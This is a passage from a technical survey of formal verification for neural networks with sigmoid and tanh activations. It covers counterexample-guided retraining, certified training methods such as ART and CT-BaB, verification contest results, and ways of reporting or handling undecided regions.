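| Third | 0.524547 | 0.986881 | 0.524547 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

The excess shrinks extremely fast but never reaches zero. Each round lowers a slightly, which moves the peak slightly to the left, so the output at the new peak is a little higher than at the point the round has just fixed. In exact arithmetic, the loop runs forever. On a real computer, the excess after the second retraining is already far below the rounding error of single precision, and a verifier with a tolerance can no longer decide whether the property holds. Retraining would then have created an undecided region.

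This matches the theory that Boetius and colleagues build on. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, proved that alternating between optimisation and an exact worst-case search converges to a robust optimum when the problem is convex in the quantities being chosen. The example is convex because a enters g linearly, and a does converge to about 0.98688, but convergence in the limit does not guarantee that the process stops. Neither the theorem nor the example covers the usual case for networks, in which all the weights are retrained together. The question that Boetius and colleagues leave open is about that case.

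### Asking for a little more than the property

A small extra margin ends the loop in this example. If retraining has to bring the output at each counterexample down to 0.2899 instead of 0.29, while the verifier still checks the original property, the first retraining sets a to about 0.98678. The peak still moves, but its height is now 0.289925, which is below 0.29, so the verifier can prove the property in the next step. The proof isn't difficult, because with a margin of 0.000075, linear bounds can settle a cell about 0.028 wide at the peak. An extra margin of 10⁻⁶ is also enough, although the loop then needs a second retraining.

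A margin also gives a general limit on the number of rounds. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) proves such a limit, with a method adapted from Mutapcic and Boyd, for a related loop that searches for an input while the weights vary. With the roles swapped, the argument applies to retraining:

1. Suppose the network after some round still fails at an input p, so f(p) is negative.
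2. Every later network has f(p) ≥ m, where m is the extra margin, because p is now in the training data.
3. If changing the weights by a distance of 1 changes f by at most L, the weights of any later network are more than m/L away from those of the failing one.
4. Only finitely many sets of weights can all be that far apart within a ball of radius R. For d weights, the number is less than (2RL/m + 1)^d.

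For the single weight a, restricted to values between 0.9 and 1, R is 0.05 and L is at most 1. With m = 0.0001, the limit is 1,001 rounds, and the loop needed one. For a network with thousands of weights, the limit is too large to be useful. The argument also assumes that every retraining reaches the margin at all the stored counterexamples, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

Most implementations of the loop include such a margin. Abate and colleagues penalise any sampled state that meets a condition by less than 0.01. In CARe, training for the next proof continues until the largest sampled error has been below 95% of the limit more than 1,000 times. *Hyperlyve* uses a smooth penalty that stays slightly above zero for points that barely pass.

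The margin, like any repair, has side effects. Lowering a to 0.98678 fixes a failure between 0.4253 and 0.6503, but it also lowers the output everywhere else. At x = 2, where nothing was wrong, the output falls from 0.0353 to 0.0221. A real training run would limit such damage by adjusting the other weights and keeping the original data in the loss.

### The worst counterexample or the first one

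Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues use a simple model to show that this can keep the loop of verification and retraining from ending. The model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative, so θ must be at least 1. Retraining picks the smallest θ that satisfies the constraints so far. If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the loop ends after one repair. But a verifier may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on toward 1/2. Each of these is a genuine counterexample, but θ always stays below 1/2, so the loop never ends.

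In the two-neuron network, a poorly chosen counterexample only slows retraining down. If the verifier always returned a point halfway between the peak and the edge of the failing interval, each retraining would leave about a quarter of the excess. After the first retraining, it would take nine more rounds to get below the excess that retraining on the worst point reaches in one.

Boetius and colleagues tested how much this matters on four sets of repair problems, including 50 for a digit classifier and 34 for aircraft collision avoidance. They modified one verifier, ERAN, to return either the worst counterexample or the first one it found. On these two sets, returning the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, as the theory suggests. Returning the first one took less time in most cases, because each search for the worst input is much slower. On the smaller networks in the other two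 sets, the two versions rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. The endless sequences that are possible in theory weren't a problem in practice, and Boetius and colleagues describe the reason as an open question.

On the digit classifier, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and they could be worse violations than those found by the early-stopping verifier. Boetius and colleagues called the verifier only once the attack found nothing more. *SpecRepair* reports that one such call is typically enough, but in these experiments the verifier often found further counterexamples, and the loop continued for several more rounds. Running the attack first also suits sigmoid and tanh networks, since their proofs are the slowest part of the loop in CARe.

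### What an undecided region can't supply

All of these loops use failing inputs. At x = 0.53 with τ = 0.29, the output is 0.0103 too high, and a small increase in a raises it by 0.786 times that increase. Training needs both the size of the error and the direction that reduces it, which here means lowering a. The real network also fails at this point, so the repair corrects an actual error.

An undecided region provides neither number. With τ = 0.31, the first pass over [0, 2] is undecided because the bounds are loose. Every input in the region satisfies the property, so the penalty is zero wherever a training program samples, and the weights don't change. The spurious counterexample at x = 0.669 doesn't help, because the network satisfies the property there too. Only the bound exceeds the limit, and lowering it would require training on the bound itself, as certified training does. Pulina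 and Tacchella's spurious points were useful because a simulator could compute the right answer, but most problems have no simulator.

Some undecided regions do contain failures that the search has missed, but retraining has nothing to work with until splitting finds one of them.

dReal's δ-sat answers fall in between. The returned state may satisfy the property, in which case its penalty is zero, retraining changes nothing, and dReal can return the same state again. The extra margin prevents this if it is larger than δ. For the two-neuron network with a training limit of 0.2899 and δ = 0.00005, every point that dReal can return has an output of at least 0.28995. It is therefore above the training limit, whether or not it breaks the property, and retraining always has something to correct.

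## Training on regions and bounds instead of points

Retraining on counterexamples can't continue once the attack stops finding them, but the verifier may still fail to prove the property. For example, Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on 400 questions about attack-resistant sigmoid networks, and 204 stayed undecided even with neuron splitting, although no attack had found a violation.

An attack depends only on the network's output, while a verifier's bound also depends on how the network computes it. Adding two more tanh neurons to the two-neuron network, one contributing 10·tanh(x) and the other −10·tanh(x), leaves the output unchanged at every input, so an attack gets the same results. But a verifier that encloses each neuron separately on [0, 2] can only show that the new pair adds at most 2.8, although the pair always adds zero.

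### A loss made from bounds

Certified training trains the network on the verifier's bounds. Where the point-based loop penalises a counterexample x by how far the margin function f(x) is below zero, certified training uses L(B), the verifier's lower bound on f over a whole box B:

loss = average over all boxes B of max(0, ε − L(B))

Here ε is a small positive number. Bound propagation consists of additions, multiplications and formulas for lines, so a program can compute the gradient of L(B) with respect to the weights and use gradient descent to raise L(B). If the loss reaches zero, L(B) is at least ε on every box. If the boxes also cover the whole region, this proves the property, apart from rounding errors.

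Earlier certified training mostly dealt with image classifiers and small boxes around individual images, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. A controller needs a guarantee over its whole operating region, and bounds over a region that large are extremely loose.

The two-neuron network shows what loose bounds do to training. With τ = 0.31 the property is true everywhere on [0, 2], so training on points leaves the network alone. Certified training changes it anyway. Suppose that training can again adjust only the weight a in

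g(x) = a·tanh(2x) − tanh(x),

and that the verifier uses the tightest separate enclosure of each neuron. Training lowers a from 1 until the upper bound on g is 0.31 in every box:

| Boxes | Highest bound before training | a after training | True peak of g after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.5487 | 0.718 | 0.098 |
| [0, 1], [1, 2] | 0.3820 | 0.907 | 0.229 |
| [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1], [1, 2] | 0.3117 | 0.998 | 0.299 |

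Nothing was wrong with the original peak of 0.300, but with one box, certified training removes two thirds of it just to make the proof succeed. If g had been fitted to data, that would be a serious loss of accuracy. With three boxes, the network hardly changes.

### Why tanh neurons drift towards their flat parts

Training can tighten a tanh neuron's enclosure by shrinking the weights that feed it, which narrows its input interval. It can also move the interval to a part of the curve that is easier to enclose. The table takes an input interval of width 1 and slides it to the right:

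| Centre of the interval | Slope of tanh at the centre | Range of outputs | Largest gap between tanh and its lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.443 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The lines are also fairly tight around zero, where tanh is nearly straight. However, a neuron there passes on almost all the error from earlier layers, while a neuron centred at 2 passes on about 7%. The flat parts have an even greater advantage with interval arithmetic, since its error depends on the range of outputs. CT-BaB, the method in Shi, Li and colleagues' paper, uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers during training because it takes little compute.

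A neuron on the flat part of its activation curve returns nearly the same number for every input in the box, so it does little to distinguish those inputs. It is also hard to move back, because the gradient for its incoming weights shrinks with the slope. This reasoning covers only single neurons. Experiments are needed to measure how many neurons in a real tanh network end up there and how much accuracy is lost, but the best-documented experiments below used ReLU.

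### ART: cutting cells during training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, combine certified training with input splitting. Their tool starts with a set of cells that cover the region and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss from the bounds on every cell, and an ordinary accuracy loss on labelled data.
2. Stop if the first loss is zero and the second is below a chosen limit.
3. Change the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.
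4. Take the 200 cells with the largest losses and cut each in half. The cut goes across the input for which the length of the interval times the sensitivity of the loss is largest.

Their worked example is a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, given the object's speed and direction. It should report every object ahead that is stationary or approaching. Interval arithmetic on the whole region puts the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625, which gives a loss of 8.4. Halving the range of each input gives four cells with losses between 2.2 and 6.5. At least 1.9 of the original loss therefore came from loose bounds, and training on it would have changed the weights too much. The loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 cells.

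They then tried the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 ReLU networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. ART produced provably safe versions of all 36 networks that violate at least one safety property, with an average accuracy of 96.1%. Without cutting cells, the safe share fell to 94% and the average accuracy to 94.5%. Lin and colleagues took the labels from the original networks, which are unsafe in places, so a correct repair can count as an error. On the nine networks that were already safe, where this problem doesn't arise, the average accuracy was 96.3% with cutting and 94.3% without.

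Retraining on points did much worse in their comparison. On eight of the networks, they added either 5,000 sampled points or all the counterexamples a verifier returned, and in most cases neither produced a safe network. They stopped the counterexample runs after 20 passes because nothing was improving. The baseline may have been weak, since Boetius and colleagues rarely had trouble with endless repair loops on their own set of aircraft networks.

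Certified training can also leave some properties unproved. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, Lin and colleagues trained a network against 500 properties. The original network satisfied 328 of them and the network trained with ART satisfied 481, but accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. The loss never reached zero, so the other 19 properties had no proof. When ART didn't cut cells, the trained network satisfied 420 properties and its accuracy was 86.3%. Finer cells helped both the proofs and the accuracy, as they do for the two-neuron network.

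*Trainify* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It trains on coarse regions of states and refines them when verification fails.

### CT-BaB: a controller and its Lyapunov function

CT-BaB trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which has to shrink by a fixed fraction at every time step. The certified region consists of the states where V is below a threshold. A state in that region counts as a violation if V shrinks too little or if the next state leaves the box of states under study. The training loss has three parts:

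- the bound on the violation over each box, as in the formula above;
- the violation at the worst point that a short gradient attack finds in each box, with a very small weight;
- a penalty when too few randomly sampled states lie in the certified region, because an empty region would satisfy the property trivially.

CT-BaB starts training from a uniform grid of about 12,000 to 58,000 boxes. After each pass through the boxes, it halves every box it can't yet verify. To choose where to cut, it tries splitting the box along each input and keeps the split whose halves have the lowest total loss. After training, αβ-CROWN verifies the result and splits boxes further where necessary. It can start from the boxes produced in training instead of the whole region.

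The controllers are ReLU networks with eight neurons per hidden layer. V is a network with Leaky ReLU activations (a ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs) for the two-input systems and a quadratic function for the others. None of them uses sigmoid or tanh. The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024:

| System | Inputs | Certified region, counterexamples | Certified region, CT-BaB | Verification time, counterexamples | Verification time, CT-BaB | Total time, counterexamples | Total time, CT-BaB |
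|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Path tracking | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor steering by lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

Certified training moves much of the work from verification to training. CT-BaB took longer overall on the six-input quadrotor, although its certified region was 16 times larger. In the last row, the region grew by a factor of 164 but still covers only about 0.1% of the box under study.

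When training stopped on the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB could prove 94% of its 20 million boxes, which left about 1.2 million undecided. αβ-CROWN examined 2.7 billion boxes to settle them. When it started from the whole region instead of the training boxes, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

The results also vary from run to run. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran CT-BaB as a baseline five times on each of nine systems. It succeeded in all five runs on only one system, and in one of the five runs on a cart balancing a pole.

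### When no separate verification is necessary

CT-BaB uses αβ-CROWN for the final proof. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) instead train a barrier certificate until the loss itself is zero. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. If such a function exists, the system can never move from a starting state to an unsafe one.

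The third condition is hard because the set where the function is zero moves whenever the weights change. Kranzlmüller and colleagues therefore split the state space in every training step, discard the parts that provably contain no zero, and bound the rate of change on the rest. The underlying theorem requires a differentiable function, and a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so in this respect the method suits smooth activations such as tanh.

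Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that training on sets succeeded on all 13 test systems in all ten runs. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verifying, succeeded in 70% of runs on one six-variable system and 80% on one eight-variable system. On the eight-variable system, FOSSIL took 48 seconds on average and training on sets took 1 second. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although they call it consistently slower. On a two-variable system with exponentials, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and training on sets took 19.

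All of these networks have at most about ten hidden neurons, yet the loss didn't always reach zero. The outcome depended on how finely the method split the state space. On the system with exponentials, a network with two hidden layers never succeeded under the two coarsest settings but succeeded in nine of ten runs under a finer one. Refining the enclosure further didn't always help, since the setting with four rounds of splitting in two succeeded in only four runs.

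### Sigmoid and tanh: better points, then a proof

The strongest recent results on S-shaped functions come from Li and colleagues, who train on points in two stages. They pass the controller's output through tanh to keep it within the motor's limits, and the Lyapunov function's output through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1.

The first stage relies on a theorem by Zubov about a function that is 0 at rest, below 1 at every state from which the system settles, and approaches 1 at the edge of that set. While the network learns this function, the states where its output is below 1 serve as an estimate of where the controller works. Each training batch mixes states inside that estimate with states near its edge, because the estimate would collapse with only outside states and nothing would make it grow with only inside ones. From time to time, Li and colleagues simulate trajectories that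 start inside the estimate and enlarge the training box to contain the ones that settle. For one simple system, the box grew from ±1 in both variables to ±27.6 and ±9.6.

The second stage is the usual counterexample loop, which searches with a gradient attack. It depends heavily on the first stage. On the cart-pole system, the counterexample loop alone never produced a verifiable controller. The first stage alone produced controllers that worked in every simulation but never passed formal verification. Both stages together succeeded in all five runs.

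Verification is harder here than for CT-BaB because the system runs in continuous time, so the proof involves the slope of the Lyapunov function V. The slopes of tanh and the sigmoid are bell-shaped curves. Li and colleagues derived lines that bound these curves directly, because breaking each one into simpler operations gave much looser bounds. The verifier has to prove that V decreases wherever its value lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, which it can adjust as it works. If it finds a counterexample in one of the worst undecided boxes, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. Everything it has already proved remains valid, so it doesn't need to start again.

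On six two-variable systems, this took between 3.0 and 3.9 seconds, where dReal took between 114 and 39,265 seconds. The inner set that the proofs leave out, where V is below c₁, was less than 0.1% of the certified region on every system. The method gets much slower in higher dimensions:

| System | Variables | Strongest evidence for the full region | Time for formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple systems | 2 | Formal proof | 3 to 4 s |
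| Cart with a pole | 4 | Formal proof | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Gradient attack finds no violation | 58 h, for a smaller claim |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | A million simulated flights all settle | none |

The smaller claim is that the quadrotor never leaves the set where V is at most 0.2. A longer attack often still found violations on the full quadrotor after extensive retraining.

Li and colleagues report certified regions at least five times larger than the baselines' on path tracking and the pendulum. This doesn't show that training on points is better than training on bounds, because CT-BaB works in discrete time and on a fixed box. For the pendulum, that box has an area of 576, so CT-BaB's certified region can't come near the 2,947 that Li and colleagues reach with a box that grows during training.

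### Points against regions on the same network

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a fair test. It builds on a training method that Yujie Yang and colleagues published in 2025. The network learns a function V that is zero or negative on a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The 2025 version is a counterexample loop that runs a gradient attack first and calls an exact solver for ReLU networks only when the attack finds no more counterexamples.

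Clement and colleagues keep that method but replace the attack. They sample states across the whole space, mark those that violate a condition, and train an ensemble of decision trees to predict where violations lie. The trees divide the space into boxes. The program takes new training points from the boxes predicted to be bad and checks each point on the real network before using it. The network still trains on points, but they now cover whole failing regions. The trees are used only in training, and the solver still produces the proof.

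Both versions trained ReLU networks with two layers of 32 neurons, with three random starts per system. "Coverage" is the share of truly safe states that the final certificate includes:

| System | Variables | Coverage, attack | Coverage, regions | Total time, attack | Total time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
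| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | timed out | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Using points from whole regions saved time on every system, but coverage improved clearly only on the robot arm and the racing car. On the cart, the failing set has curved edges that boxes fit badly. The times are rough because they come from only three runs each. The attack's times on the robot arm have a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is impossible if every run stayed within the stated limit of 150 minutes (9,000 seconds).

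A further experiment drew counterexamples by uniform random sampling instead of from the trees. On the pendulum, training then took 1,934 steps instead of 1,563. On the six-dimensional robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 steps, while training with the trees took about 2,100.

No study seems to have compared training on points with training on bounds for the same tanh or sigmoid network. Training on regions did better in the ReLU results, but this may not carry over. Certified training can make a ReLU neuron exactly linear over a box by keeping it on or off throughout, whereas a tanh neuron can be enclosed tightly only if its interval is narrow or lies on a flat part of the curve. Networks trained with these methods may also still be hard to verify, as the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe had a set of questions called "challenging certified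 training".

Clement and colleagues' trees would be the easiest part to reuse, since they need only the network's outputs and would work unchanged with tanh. Their solver would not work with tanh because its exact encoding relies on ReLU being piecewise linear. A tanh version would need a verifier based on bounds for the final proof, which could again leave some regions undecided.

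## How much stays undecided and what is done with it

After splitting, retraining or certified training, a verifier still has to attempt a proof, and it may leave the question undecided. How often this happens depends heavily on the networks, questions and time limits the researchers chose.

### Contest networks that contain sigmoids

Four question sets in the 2026 contest use networks with sigmoids:

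- dist_shift: a digit classifier joined to a network that shears the digit, the setup that Wu and colleagues used
- nn4sys: networks inside computer systems, such as one that predicts where a database stores a record
- ml4acopf: networks that predict settings for a power grid, followed by formulas that measure how far the prediction breaks the grid's limits
- yolo: a cut-down object detector

Ladner and colleagues report these numbers of correct answers, counting proofs and counterexamples together:

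| Set | Questions | αβ-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
| yolo | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 8 |

αβ-CROWN answered 400 of the 407 questions, which leaves 1.7% undecided. SuperSimple, which never splits, answered 112. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting doesn't explain the whole gap. CORA and n2v, which are not in the table, also settled all of dist_shift.

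These numbers are a poor guide to S-shaped networks because most of the neurons are ReLU. In ml4acopf, for example, the network that makes the predictions uses only ReLU, and the sigmoids are in the formulas applied after it. The organisers list the network types for 25 of their 30 question sets, and tanh appears in none of those entries. The results also don't show why a question stayed open, since a timeout, a crash and an answer of "unknown" all score zero.

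The undecided share depends as much on the choice of questions as on the tool. On the vision-transformer set, it is 0% if ACT's proofs are right, which the organisers can't check, and 38.5% if αβ-CROWN's result is the best. The set's designers removed the questions that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

The "challenging certified training" set shows how the undecided share can differ between a full set of questions and a contest selection, though its networks use ReLU. Its designer first ran αβ-CROWN on all 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. The contest used 60 of these questions, 18 of them chosen because they had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, the same tool left 22 of the 60 (37%) undecided.

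### Networks built only from sigmoid or tanh

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), which König later included in the thesis, tested verification tools on networks with only S-shaped activations. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools date from around the 2021 and 2022 contests, before αβ-CROWN could split S-shaped neurons. It used six networks for each combination of activation function and data set, with 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per query.

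| Networks | Tools | Violated | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, tanh | VeriNet | 29 | 527 | 44 |
| Digits, tanh | αβ-CROWN | 28 | 291 | 281 |
| Digits, sigmoid | VeriNet | 37 | 544 | 19 |
| Digits, sigmoid | αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB | 35 | 272 | 293 |
| Photographs, tanh | αβ-CROWN | 494 | 3 | 103 |
| Photographs, sigmoid | αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB | 481 | 66 | 53 |

The tanh row for photographs shows 497 of 600 questions settled, 494 of them by counterexamples. αβ-CROWN proved three of the remaining 106, which leaves 103 undecided.

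More time would probably not have helped. The tanh questions that αβ-CROWN solved took about a second on average, out of the hour it was allowed. Other failures were unrelated to bounds. MN-BaB returned an error on every tanh question. VeriNet settled none of the 1,200 questions about photographs. It searches for counterexamples, and αβ-CROWN found hundreds there, so VeriNet probably couldn't process those networks at all.

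The share left undecided also depends on the size of the perturbation. At 0.012, the size used in the table, VeriNet left 7% of the tanh questions about digits undecided. Across nine sizes from 0.004 to 0.04, it left 20% undecided.

### Controllers with sigmoid or tanh neurons

Another annual competition covers networks that control a physical system. The 2026 results are in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The table gives the running times of three of the four tools on the controllers with S-shaped neurons:

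| System | Network | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating arm | sigmoid, 3×20 | verified, 4.7 s | verified, 7.1 s | verified, 0.15 s |
| Same cart | tanh output, 3×20 | verified, 2.4 s | verified, 5.9 s | verified, 0.12 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | sigmoid, 3×64 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | sigmoid, 3×64 | verified, 33 s | verified, 58 min | undecided |
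| Spacecraft docking | tanh, 2×256 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The fourth tool, immrax, solves a slightly different problem because it assumes the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It verified both versions of the cart. For attitude control, the results table marks the property as falsified, but the text reports a proof.

Most of the starting regions are tiny. In the attitude problem, each of the six variables starts in an interval of width 0.01. The quadrotor problem has a larger region, with six variables ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, and CROWN-Reach had to cut it into 1,024 pieces.

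Sasaki and colleagues blame the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit for the failures on the docking problem, but the thin margin is probably at least as important. JuliaReach proved the same speed limit for starting velocities between −0.14 and 0.14, half the original range, which raises the margin at the start from about 0.007 to about 0.205.

### Counting undecided regions as unsafe

The simplest treatment is to group undecided regions with violated ones. Researchers who study image classifiers do this when they report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier has proved robust. One of the ReLU classifiers behind the "challenging certified training" set labels 85.4% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 60.3%. The verifier timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share of images that are both correctly labeled and robust is between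 60.3% and 74.6%.

On the map of the two-neuron network with τ = 0.29 and 256 cells, the property fails on 11.3% of the domain. Counting undecided cells as unsafe raises the unsafe share to 11.7% with linear bounds and 14.5% with interval arithmetic.

This rule ensures that no unsafe input is labelled safe, but a network can fail because it is hard to verify rather than because it is wrong. An engineer who applied the rule to the docking controller would have to reject the whole starting region, even though simulations indicate that the controller works. The rule also distorts comparisons between networks, since a small improvement in the verifier can raise the score of an unchanged network.

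### Reporting the undecided share

An undecided share describes the cells and the time limit as much as the network. The table gives the share of [0, 2] that stays undecided for the two-neuron network with τ = 0.29:

| Cells | Undecided with intervals | Undecided with lines |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 28.1% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 20.3% | 3.1% |
| 128 | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 7.0% | 0.8% |
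| 1,024 | about 1.7% | 0.2% |

In every row, linear bounds leave only the two mixed cells undecided, though a reader who saw only "37.5%" and "0.2%" would think the figures came from two very different networks.

The time limit has a similar effect. Suppose the tool starts with the whole interval and halves whatever is undecided. After 29 boxes, interval arithmetic has reached cells of width 0.0625 and leaves 28.1% undecided, while the linear bounds have reached 0.0078 and leave 0.8%. Interval arithmetic needs 117 boxes to reach a width of 0.0078, and it still leaves 7.0% undecided. The linear bounds would therefore leave less undecided in the same time even if they took four times as long per box.

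The undecided share also depends on the domain. For x above 2, g is always below 0.04, so extending the interval map from [0, 2] to [0, 10] with the same cell width leaves the same 18 undecided cells. The share falls from 7.0% to 1.4% only because the added region is large and easy to decide.

The undecided shares reported in two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same domain, cell width, time limit and treatment of mixed cells, which is rare.

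Volume has a further problem in many dimensions, because it shrinks much faster than the widths of the intervals. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property for the full starting region, but it succeeded when each of the six intervals was 100 times narrower. That smaller region has a trillionth of the volume, which leaves 99.9999999999% undecided. For the spacecraft, halving two of the four intervals leaves 75% undecided. Neither percentage is a probability of failure, because a real system doesn't start at random points spread evenly over a box. The faster starts that JuliaReach left out also come closest to breaking the speed limit.

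### Taking undecided regions out of the permitted domain

An engineer can instead restrict the claim to the inputs that the verifier has settled, as with JuliaReach's smaller starting regions. The spacecraft proof is useful if the operators can ensure that docking starts with each velocity component at or below 0.14. The quadrotor proof requires each starting position to be within 0.004 of the target value, which is 4 millimetres if the unit is metres, and few operators could guarantee that.

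Verifying a Lyapunov function V requires excluding a small region around the resting state, because V and its rate of change are both zero at that state by construction, which leaves no margin. Halving the cells next to the resting state doesn't help, because about as many stay undecided after every round, as in the cluster problem.

Chang and colleagues therefore ask dReal only about states outside a small ball around the origin, where the sum of the squared variables is at least a small constant ε. They exclude the smaller states because values very close to zero cause numerical trouble such as underflow, where a computer rounds a tiny value to zero, and because disturbances this small don't matter physically. They also choose dReal's tolerance δ much smaller than ε. At the edge of the ball, V is positive only by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so a larger δ would produce spurious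 counterexamples there.

Excluding a small interval of inputs also makes it possible to verify the two-neuron network when τ exactly equals the peak of g, which splitting alone cannot do. Without the inputs between 0.52 and 0.54, which are 1% of the domain, the margin is about 0.00007. Linear bounds can then prove the claim with cells about 0.015 wide next to the excluded interval.

Excluding the ball weakens the theorem a little. Because V decreases everywhere outside the ball, the system must eventually enter the smallest level set of V that contains the ball and then stay there, as long as that set fits inside the verified region. The proof doesn't show that the system comes to rest. This is usually acceptable, and a separate argument can often cover the ball because a controlled system is nearly linear close to rest.

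An undecided cell in the middle of a map is much harder to exclude. Unless the safety proof for a neighbouring cell covers all of the system's future motion, the system may move from that cell into the undecided one. Excluding the undecided cell then requires proving that the system stays out of it, which is a new verification problem.

### Watching for undecided inputs at run time

If a system can't avoid an undecided region, a second program can check for it during operation. The program stores a list of the undecided and violated boxes, checks whether each new input falls inside one, and if so hands control to a simpler backup controller or a person. The check is fast for systems with a few inputs.

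Measurement error enlarges the flagged region. If the sensor that supplies x to the two-neuron network can be off by 0.01, the interval flagged with 256 cells and linear bounds has to grow from 0.422–0.656 to 0.412–0.666, which raises the flagged share of the domain from 11.7% to 12.7%. The backup also has to keep the system safe starting from the state in which it takes over, and a warning at the edge of an unsafe region may come too late. Frequent false alarms are also a risk, because people learn to ignore them.

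Enforcing a simple limit on the output doesn't require the map, because a program can compute g(x) and cap it at 0.29. That doesn't work for robustness, which concerns all the images near the current one, or for a controller whose failure would happen several steps later. A robustness monitor would have to run a verifier on every new image. The contest allows 100 seconds for each question in several of its image sets, which is far too long for a camera in a moving car.

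### Estimating how often the property fails

When no proof can be found, random sampling can still bound the failure rate. If n independent samples all satisfy the property, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues simulated a million flights of the full quadrotor, and all of them settled, so fewer than about three flights in a million should fail if real flights start from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

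Conformal prediction is a related method. In its simplest form, the user runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the highest output, m. If a 1,000th input comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to give the highest output, so the new output exceeds m with a probability of at most 1/1,000. If m is below the limit, the user can report that the property holds for a new input with a probability of about 99.9%. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way for networks with curved activations or many layers.

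Both methods can miss a real violation. With τ = 0.30028, the two-neuron network violates the property only on a narrow interval, 0.19% of the domain. A sample of 999 uniform inputs misses that interval about one time in seven. The user would then report that the property holds on 99.9% of inputs, although the true rate is 99.8%. More seriously, the user would not know that the property is false. The conformal guarantee is still correct, because it holds only on average over all the samples that might have been drawn.

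Even knowing the correct violation rate may not be enough. A controller that updates every 0.1 seconds, like the one in the quadrotor problem, makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 0.1% of them violated the property, there would be 36 violations an hour. For robustness questions, the rate is also a poor guide to the worst case, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random.

NNV, the contest entry that finished fifth in 2026, includes a conformal method for networks too large for its exact and approximate proofs. Its developers state that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues include the same description for 2025. The newer tool n2v also offers a conformal method. The contest has no separate category for probabilistic answers, so its tables put all of NNV's "verified" results in one column. On a set of large photograph classifiers, NNV has 93 verified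 results and PyRAT has 88. The tables don't show how many of the 93, if any, are probabilistic, so a reader who needs proofs would need to check which method produced each answer.
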